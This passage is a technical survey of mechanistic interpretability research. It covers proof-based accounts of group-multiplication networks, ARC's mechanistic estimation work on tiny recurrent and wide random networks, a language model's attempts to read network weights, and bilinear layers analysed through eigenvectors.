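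The average of 50.4% is misleading because most individual bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. The 55 networks that fit the account contribute essentially all of the average (0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4%). Wu and colleagues found that the other 45 departed from the account in two ways. In some, the units did not share a single list of numbers. These tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked units for some of the pairs of vectors, and may have been approximating the full sum in the way Yip and colleagues described for modular addition.

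All 100 networks satisfied the earlier descriptions: their units used single representations and were nearly constant on cosets. A researcher who checked only those properties would have had no reason to suspect that nearly half of the networks worked differently. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gap when they tried and failed to prove bounds. The account also failed to fit 48% of the networks for S4 and 78% of those for A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

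The coset verifier's 0% bound doesn't show that the coset account is false. The verifier's idealized networks had positive margins, but the possible errors were much larger. Where the account leaves weights unspecified, the verifier has to use the worst case, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. As with the proofs about the largest number, a bad bound may reflect only a clumsy translation of the account into a proof. A tight bound obtained with less computation is much stronger evidence for an account than a vacuous bound is against one.

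### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had tested their account with interventions on 128 networks, and said the results made them confident that they understood the mechanism. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so it has no useful cosets. The table gives the accuracy after each intervention.

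| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

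Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues had cited the drop in loss when ReLU is replaced with the absolute value as evidence against the matrix account, but the loss dropped for addition too. Splitting ReLU(*t*) into *t*/2 and |*t*|/2, as Yip and colleagues did, explains why. In the formula for the logits, the differences *a*<sub>*g*(*m*)</sub> − *a<sub>m</sub>* always add up to zero, so only the absolute values matter. The replacement therefore only doubles the logits, which lowers the loss if the answers are already right.

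The coset account can be partly defended. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, and they regard the exact cosets in S5 as a special case of the same idea. If so, the interventions may have detected a property that both kinds of network share: inputs cancel when the answer belongs to a particular set. But Stander and colleagues' claim was about exact cosets, and these tests could not distinguish it from the broader claim.

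He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general condition for when experiments can settle such a question. Suppose we want to establish a claim about a network's mechanism with an error probability of at most α. Let *D* be the average information per trial that distinguishes the network from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. Then the expected number of trials is at least

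$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

If *D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. One of their examples is a pair of networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a certain delay. Observing those outputs cannot distinguish the two networks, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Stander and colleagues did intervene inside the network, but repeating their interventions on more networks would not have helped much, because the rival accounts predicted the same directions.

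### Whether the weights determine one algorithm

Networks that behave alike need not use the same mechanism. Different random seeds lead to different representations of S5, and some S5 networks use ρ-sets while others depart from them. The same was true of the 30 recurrent networks He and colleagues studied, which judge whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

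*Math for AI safety* describes an exception, a result by Marchetti and colleagues about a special class of networks whose function determines their weights, up to a change of basis at each unit. If the weights meet a further condition, one can also read the group's whole multiplication table off them. The networks for S5 have no such guarantee.

The other question is whether a given set of weights has only one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search by brute force. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. In networks with up to five units per layer, the median number of interpretations rose from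 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't eliminate the problem.

One unit can have several interpretations. If a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. It is clear from the weights that the unit adds. The ambiguity arises when a researcher describes it as a logic gate, because the rules for doing so permit both thresholds. Méloux and colleagues' figures therefore show that common criteria for a good explanation are too permissive, not that the weights are ambiguous about what each part calculates.

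The same difficulty affects a popular test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, replace those activations with ones from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a complicated enough mapping can match any algorithm to any deep network perfectly. In experiments, even networks with random weights got nearly perfect scores. Such a mapping can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

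One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes disagreement over whether this is too strict or still too permissive. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear mapping captures. The paper reports no known such case in a pretrained large language model.

The ρ-set verifier constrains the researcher much more than these tests do, because the account has to produce actual weights, and the resulting network has to be close to the real one. This rules out a vague or freely adjustable mapping. But the verifier can't select a single description of those weights. Wu and colleagues give a second reading of their formula, in which the network separates the identity matrix from all the other matrices with a plane. The two readings are algebraically equivalent, so nothing about the network could favor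 one over the other. This is harmless, since both make the same predictions for every input and every change to the weights.

It may sometimes be enough to know that two networks use the same algorithm, without being able to state it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for this by altering parts of each network that don't affect the task. They then check whether the networks' activations differ more from each other than from those of their own altered versions. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the networks and near 0 if it always can.

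To test this, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 networks for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "John gave the drink to" with the right name. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits for this task. The method compares activations on 200 sentences, so unlike the ρ-set proofs, it offers no guarantee about other inputs.

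## Tiny networks that resist full explanation

Even a small neural network can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has also put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 weights, without success.

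Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds on the accuracy of a network with 8,320 weights, but the bound from even their best compact proof was several percentage points below the true accuracy. ARC wants an account that lets one calculate a network's accuracy more closely than this, with no more computation than testing would take.

### Mechanistic estimates

For ARC, explaining a network's performance means producing a mechanistic estimate of it, which is deduced from the network's structure without assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the rule with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Suppose the inputs are 20-bit strings, and a rough look at the network's structure suggests an average output of 0. An ordinary tester would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate can include only the 1s from the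 100 strings checked, out of 1,048,576, so it is about 0.0001. If the network outputs 1 on every string, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the mechanistic estimate can't be 1 until that explanation is found.

The rule therefore allows running the network, even on random inputs, but not extrapolating from the results. ARC also applies the rule to a network's parts. For example, if two units are correlated on 100 samples, the rule forbids an estimator from treating them as correlated in general. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

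A mechanistic estimate also differs from a proof because it has no guarantee. It may treat two quantities as independent when nothing in the known structure connects them. Gross and colleagues had to allow for thousands of small errors all adding up in the same direction, whereas an estimator may assume they mostly cancel.

ARC grades these estimates in two ways. The more practical one is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained, measured in bits. A check that had a 1 in 2 probability of coming out as it did by chance adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11. Any accuracy that is still surprising given the explanation adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of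 optimization used to select the weights.

### Ten weights

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x\,W_{\text{in}}+W_{\text{rec}}\,h_{\text{old}}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{logits}=W_{\text{out}}\,h_{\text{final}}$$

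Here *h* is the list of hidden activations, all initially zero, *x* is the number just read, and the three matrices *W* hold the weights. One of these networks has two hidden units and 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. It reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*, so the second-largest number is the smaller one.

Rescaling the hidden units gives an equivalent network whose input weights are 1 and −1. After the first step, the units hold ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). After the second, they hold

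$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(y-a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\right)$$

$$v=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(-y+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\right)$$

The weights show that *a* and *d* are between 0 and 1, while *b* and *c* are at least 1. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. The signs of the output weights make Δ equal to *Qv* − *Pu*, with *P* and *Q* positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when *y* is smaller than *x* and negative when *y* is larger. For positive *x*, there are three cases:

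| Where *y* lies | Active units | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Above *cx* | First | *P*(*ax* − *y*) |
| Between *ax* and *cx* | Both | (*aP* + *cQ*)*x* − (*P* + *Q*)*y* |
| Below *ax* | Second | *Q*(*cx* − *y*) |

Δ always has the right sign in the first and last rows. In the first row, *y* is larger than *x*, and *ax* is at most *x*, so Δ is negative. The line *y* = *x* runs through the middle case, so the network's accuracy depends on how closely the coefficients *aP* + *cQ* and *P* + *Q* agree. They agree to about 1 part in 2,048. For negative *x*, *b* replaces *a* and *d* replaces *c* in the formulas, and the middle coefficients agree about as closely.

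The network's errors lie in two thin wedges between the line *y* = *x* and the line where Δ is zero, one for positive and one for negative *x*. If the coefficients differ by a fraction δ, each wedge has an angle of about δ/2. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, so the error rate is

$$\frac{\delta}{2\pi}=\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

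This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. When ARC ran the network, the measured error rate was very close to the calculated one. The formulas also show how to build a perfect network. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all 1, the units hold ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*), and equal output weights give the right answer every time.

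ARC's surprise accounting for the trained network goes as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in the four cases with one active unit | 4 |
| Agreement to 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> in the two cases with both units active | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third line follows from the second by the formulas above, so 36 bits may be enough. ARC considers it plausible that about 40 bits of optimization went into the network, since training probably had to tune the middle coefficients to be nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming full understanding, though the 40-bit estimate is a judgment about the training and not a measurement.

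### Thirty-two weights and approximate symmetries

Going through the cases one by one works here because there are only six. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and every case adds to the surprise. In a much deeper network, the total surprise would exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most information that training could have put into them.

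The network for lists of three numbers has four hidden units, 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%. Its units could in principle switch on and off in 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 combinations over the three steps. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. In the perfect two-number network, for example, if we reverse the signs of *x* and *y*, the two hidden units swap values and Δ changes sign. Checking the cases with positive *x* therefore also covers those with negative *x*. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so using them introduces some error.

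ARC estimated the 32-weight network's accuracy in two ways, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC also added noise to the weights and measured the estimates' average error over many noisy versions. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the ten-weight network. ARC also used the analysis to write weights by hand that give the right answer 99.99% of the time.

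### 432 weights

The network for lists of ten numbers has 16 hidden units and is 95.3% accurate. There are far too many cases to go through, even after using symmetries to reduce their number, so ARC looked for units with a recognizable role.

Units 2 and 4 get almost no input from the other 14. With their weights rounded, each step updates them like this:

$$u_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2+u_4)\qquad\qquad u_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-u_2-u_4)$$

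Together they keep track of the largest number so far. If *m* is the sum of the two units before a step, their new sum is *m* + ReLU(*x* − *m*), which is whichever of *m* and *x* is larger. Unit 2 holds the maximum as it was one step earlier, and unit 4 holds the latest increase. On the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, the two units hold 0 and 0.5 after the first number, then 0.5 and 0.7, then 1.2 and 0. (The maximum starts at zero, so negative numbers never count.)

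Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes the maximum so far minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third-latest. Omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest. For 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2. Only the second maximum differs, so the second number is the largest and 0.8 is the second-largest.

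ARC used this idea to write weights for a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so they can't work in quite the same way. ARC could not match 11 of the trained units to handmade ones, and most of those 11 have many strong connections. The analysis also rounds the weights, which causes larger errors for the more complicated units.

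The formulas for the five units describe those units well, but they don't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%. Measuring how often it is right is easier, and sampling does it almost immediately. One run takes about 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to find a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network.

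### The matching sampling principle

ARC nevertheless conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture, as ARC states it, is that every network architecture *M* has a mechanistic estimator *G*. For any weights θ, there is also an explanation π, not much longer than the weights themselves, that makes *G* competitive. If *G* has about as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε<sup>2</sup> times, then

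$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling 1/ε<sup>2</sup> inputs. The network's input has two parts, *c* and *x*, so *G* has to estimate a different average for each *c* using the same explanation, π. If there were only one average, π could contain its value.

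The reason to believe this is that an average far from what a rough analysis predicts must have a cause. Suppose a network with 100-bit inputs outputs 1 on 49% of them, but the analysis predicts 50%. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and compute the exact average.

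An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it. Under a second version of the conjecture, a program can build the explanation by tracking the network's training, in about the time the training takes. The explanation might be as long and unreadable as the network itself. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". If it worked, we could have strong evidence from a network's weights without anyone understanding how the network operates.

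### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had its clearest success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output on normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running the network.

The average output of a first-layer unit is easy to calculate. If a unit has input weights 3 and 4, the weighted sum of its inputs has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup> = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Because the sum is normally distributed, its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

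In later layers, the sums are no longer exactly normal. The algorithm describes their distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to some maximum order *K*. It approximates the effect of each ReLU. The first-order cumulant of the output is the estimate, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n<sup>K</sup>* in networks of width *n*.

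Sampling takes on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> operations to reach a squared error of about ε<sup>2</sup>, while the best version of the algorithm takes on the order of *n*/ε<sup>2</sup>. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and ε<sup>2</sup> no larger than about 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. They also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, comparing its estimates with averages over 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the algorithm needed about a thousandth as many operations as sampling for the same error. With four, it needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many, and sometimes fewer. Its advantage was even greater for rare outputs. With eight layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations. In running time, the unoptimized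 code was often slower than sampling.

Random weights make this possible by keeping the higher-order cumulants small, but training can make them large. Suppose three units each output 1 or −1, and after training their product is always 1. Any two of them can look independent, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would predict a product of 1 half the time. The third-order cumulant captures the pattern, but a layer of 256 units has about 17 million combinations for third-order cumulants and 10<sup>24</sup> for tenth-order ones. An estimator for trained networks would need a way to identify the ones that matter.

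ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's information after each step of training. ARC expects this to be much harder, and its work on trained networks is at an early stage. In 2025, it reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

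Even the base case is incomplete, because the algorithm breaks down in deep networks. In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on it. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling. AIcrowd scored entries by their squared error within a fixed budget of operations. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best first-phase methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. The first-phase result shows that sampling is hard to beat even on untrained networks, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about what is possible.

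In the longer term, ARC plans to detect structure as training adds it to a network, pass that structure to an estimator of how often the network would do something catastrophic, and train the network to lower the estimate. Reading only the finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that, in practice, its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Analyzing the weights of a network scrambled this way would be no better than testing it. One ARC researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

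### Language models as readers of weights

ARC wants a specialized algorithm to read the weights. Two studies from November 2026 instead gave the weights of small networks, as text, to a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5. One is by Kundu, whose tests on attention heads and sycophancy let Claude compute with the weights, but Claude had no tools in the tests below. The other, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), concerns image classifiers with about 125,000 weights.

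| Study | What the networks do | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu | Play one of four Atari games | Which game? | 14 of 20 |
| Kundu | Perform one of four control tasks | Which task? | 7 of 20, and 6 of 20 in a second version |
| Kundu | Draw circles, squares or triangles | Which shape? | 9 of 15 |
| Ahmed | Classify photos of vehicles and animals (CIFAR-10) | Which dataset? | 2 of 2 |
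| Ahmed | Classify Japanese characters | Which dataset? | 0 of 2 |
| Ahmed | Tell cats from dogs | Which dataset? | 1 of 2 |
| Ahmed | Classify photos of fast food | Which dataset? | 0 of 3 |
| Ahmed | Classify satellite images, with 99.57% accuracy | What do the images show? | 0 of 1 |

Claude did find real structure. The Atari networks take the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input, and Claude correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights. In Pong and Breakout, it recognized the game by matching those bytes to published memory maps that it remembered from training. It had no map that fitted Ms. Pac-Man and got that game wrong in all five attempts.

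For the control tasks, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that all four networks had the same shape. That shape happened to match one of the tasks, a lunar lander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts, some of which used rearranged copies of the networks. In the second version, which had a different shape, Claude named an unrelated benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. The other seven responses were correct, and they were the only ones that mentioned unused inputs. In one of those seven, Claude reasoned from the weights instead of guessing from the shape. It argued that training never changes the weights of an unused input, so those weights should still have the pattern they started with.

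Ahmed tested structure separately from meaning by reordering CIFAR-10's ten classes. The standard order puts the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, but it named the individual classes according to the standard order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. In the satellite network, it found a feature that favors output 4 and called that output "frog", but output 4 is trees, and the feature responds most strongly to trees.

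When Ahmed scrambled the values within each of a CIFAR-10 network's weight arrays, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Claude also correctly inferred that another network's training had stopped after about three updates. That network stored running averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their previous value at each update, and many of them were close to 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 0.73.

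These experiments don't prove that the meanings are absent from the weights. The classifiers' inputs are pixel colors, so a reader could in principle work out what kind of picture each output responds to. But Claude had no calculator, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. Ahmed also ran most of the tests only once. Ahmed suggests giving Claude one specific input and asking for the exact logits, which would test more directly whether it can follow a computation through the middle layers.

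## Bilinear layers: networks built so that weights can be analyzed directly

Some researchers have changed the network's architecture to make its weights easier to analyze. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) replaced the ReLU in an MLP layer with multiplication, so that standard linear algebra can split the layer's weights into simple parts. They split the weights "without using inputs", but in language models they needed a lot of text to decide what to split and to name the parts.

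### Replacing ReLU with multiplication

An ordinary MLP layer has a ReLU between its two matrices, so we can't multiply them into a single matrix. An input's effect depends on which units are active, and that depends on all the other inputs. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the network as dividing the space of inputs into regions and computing a different linear function in each.

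A bilinear layer multiplies its input by two matrices, *W* and *V*, and then multiplies the results together, entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Another matrix then combines these products into the layer's outputs. Many recent language models already use gated layers, which work the same way except that one of the two factors first goes through a nonlinear function. In 2023, Lee Sharkey proposed removing that function to make the layers easier to interpret.

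Any output of a bilinear layer, such as the logit for the digit 3, is a sum of products of two inputs. We can therefore write it with a matrix *Q* that has an entry for each pair of inputs. The order of a pair makes no difference to the product, so we can average *Q<sub>ij</sub>* and *Q<sub>ji</sub>* to make *Q* symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors *e<sub>i</sub>* (taken here to have length 1) with real eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, and the output becomes

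$$x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. The patterns don't interact, so we can study them one at a time.

The smallest example is a unit that computes *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Its matrix has 0.5 in the two off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2:

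$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

For inputs of 3 and 5, the two terms are 16 and −1, which add up to 15. If either input is 0, the terms cancel and the unit outputs 0. For inputs of 4 and 0, for example, they are 4 and −4.

The formula holds for every input, so it can be used to bound the error from leaving eigenvectors out. If all the omitted eigenvalues are between −0.01 and 0.01, the omitted terms change the output by at most 0.01 times the squared length of the input. For an input of length 10, the change is at most 1. Pearce and colleagues think bounds of this kind could eventually provide better safety guarantees.

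### Digits and clothes

Their image classifiers have an embedding, one bilinear layer and an unembedding. For each class, they computed the eigenvectors of its logit and used the embedding weights to turn them into pictures. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The leading negative eigenvector for 4 covers an area that, if filled in, would probably make the digit a 9. In a clothing classifier, the eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

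Looking at only one of these pictures can be misleading. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels out this response to 4s.

Only a few of the eigenvalues are large. In the earlier version, keeping ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors were similar across networks trained from different random seeds, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction).

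The pictures also showed a flaw that was not apparent from the network's high accuracy. Without regularization, the eigenvectors had large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely on. This suggests that the network had memorized odd training images. Adding random noise during training removed these large values and, in the earlier version, raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors. Noise increased that number, according to the measurements in Pearce and colleagues' appendix, although their main text says that noise reduced it.

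Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge to work out a classifier's hidden rule, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one dominant eigenvector, which matched the target picture. But this rule suits the method unusually well, because a squared match is the same for a pattern and its negative. The method also can't be used on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

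Finally, Pearce and colleagues used the weights to construct masks that, when added to images of other digits, make the classifier label them as 3s. Adding an eigenvector would also excite other eigenvectors that overlap with it, so they chose a mask that excites one eigenvector and has no overlap with the other nine in the top ten. For example, if two eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. They made these masks without running the network. When they tested the masks on images, accuracy fell much further than with randomly shuffled masks. Another mask exploited the memorized edge pixels. To make that one, they used data to find pixels that were on in less than 1% of images.

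For a network this simple, however, a tester could get the same eigenvectors without seeing the weights. Each logit is quadratic, so its values on images with one or two lit pixels determine the whole matrix. With 784 pixels, that takes 307,720 runs. The tester would have to see the logits and know that the layer is bilinear, but the weights contain no further information about what the network computes. A quadratic function also can't contain a hidden exception like the one the extra ReLU unit creates in the doctored absolute-value network, because a quadratic that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. The analysis therefore works partly because the architecture rules out most of the functions a tester would worry about. Stacking layers weakens this restriction. Three bilinear layers compute polynomials of degree eight, which have about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> coefficients for 784 pixels.

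### Features in a language model

We can view an eigenvector of an image classifier as an image because we know which pixel each entry corresponds to. In the middle of a language model, an eigenvector is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and there is no ready-made list of outputs to decompose. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to supply both the meanings and the outputs. These autoencoders are separate networks trained on a model's activations to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the directions features and usually name them by looking at the text that activates them most.

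The main language model has six layers and about 33 million weights, and was trained on simple children's stories. Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders on its MLP inputs and outputs, using about 150 million tokens. They studied an output feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". The weights indicate that this feature depends on the product of two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one that promotes words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect alone. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 for the simple product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Activations predicted from only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ones, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

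Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. They also examined many features in three models with up to 335 million weights. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures include only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs.

The results also depend on how long the autoencoder was trained. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model's weights did not change. So the finding that a few eigenvectors are enough depends partly on the autoencoder, and someone with a worse one would have concluded that the same layer was much more complicated.

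### Which results survive without data

| Result | What came from outside the weights |
|---|---|
| Exact split of a chosen output into eigenvectors | Nothing, once someone has chosen the output |
| Pictures of digit and clothing features | Pixel positions and class names |
| A few eigenvectors are enough for digits | Accuracy on test images |
| Masks that mislead the classifier | Test images, to measure the effect |
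| Negation circuit | Text, to learn the features, name them and check the prediction |
| A few eigenvectors approximate most language features | Text, to learn the features and check the prediction |

Output directions can also be computed from the weights. Pearce and colleagues did this for digits with a higher-order singular value decomposition, which finds the output directions that the layer affects most. The top direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from 5, which has a prominent horizontal one. They could describe this direction because they knew the classes. In a language model, the same calculation would give a direction without a known meaning. Other researchers split the weights into components to find the units themselves.

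### Names from a text encoder

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) named directions in CLIP without training a dictionary. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The researchers applied singular value decomposition to the OV matrix of each attention head in the image encoder's last four layers. These matrices are linear, so the network doesn't need to be bilinear. The decomposition splits each matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to, and ranks the pairs by strength. This gave 4,096 output directions, which they described with short lists of phrases. One list includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another includes "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

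The phrases come from ConceptNet, a public database with about 1.35 million terms. Gentile and colleagues call the method "fully data-free", but they had to run CLIP's text encoder, which is half of the model, to convert the phrases to vectors. They also subtracted an average image vector, computed from a large collection of photographs, to make image and text vectors comparable. So they found the directions from the weights alone, but they needed other data to interpret them. The descriptions also depend on the list of phrases, and shorter lists reproduced the directions less accurately.

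The names are accurate enough to be useful. Gentile and colleagues used composite images of birds against backgrounds, often from the wrong habitat. They had a language model pick the directions whose phrases were about backgrounds or places. Removing these directions raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the worst group of images. Removing random directions slightly lowered accuracy. The method helped much less with unsafe content. For unsafe text queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe image rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for a version of CLIP trained for this purpose.

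For language models, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) rotates a neuron's weights until they separate into directions that each strongly promote a few tokens from the model's vocabulary, then uses those tokens to name the directions. This also doesn't require running the model.

### Several bilinear layers

In a network with two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer becomes an output to decompose in the first. With 300 dimensions, each digit can have as many as 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors, and the number grows exponentially with depth.

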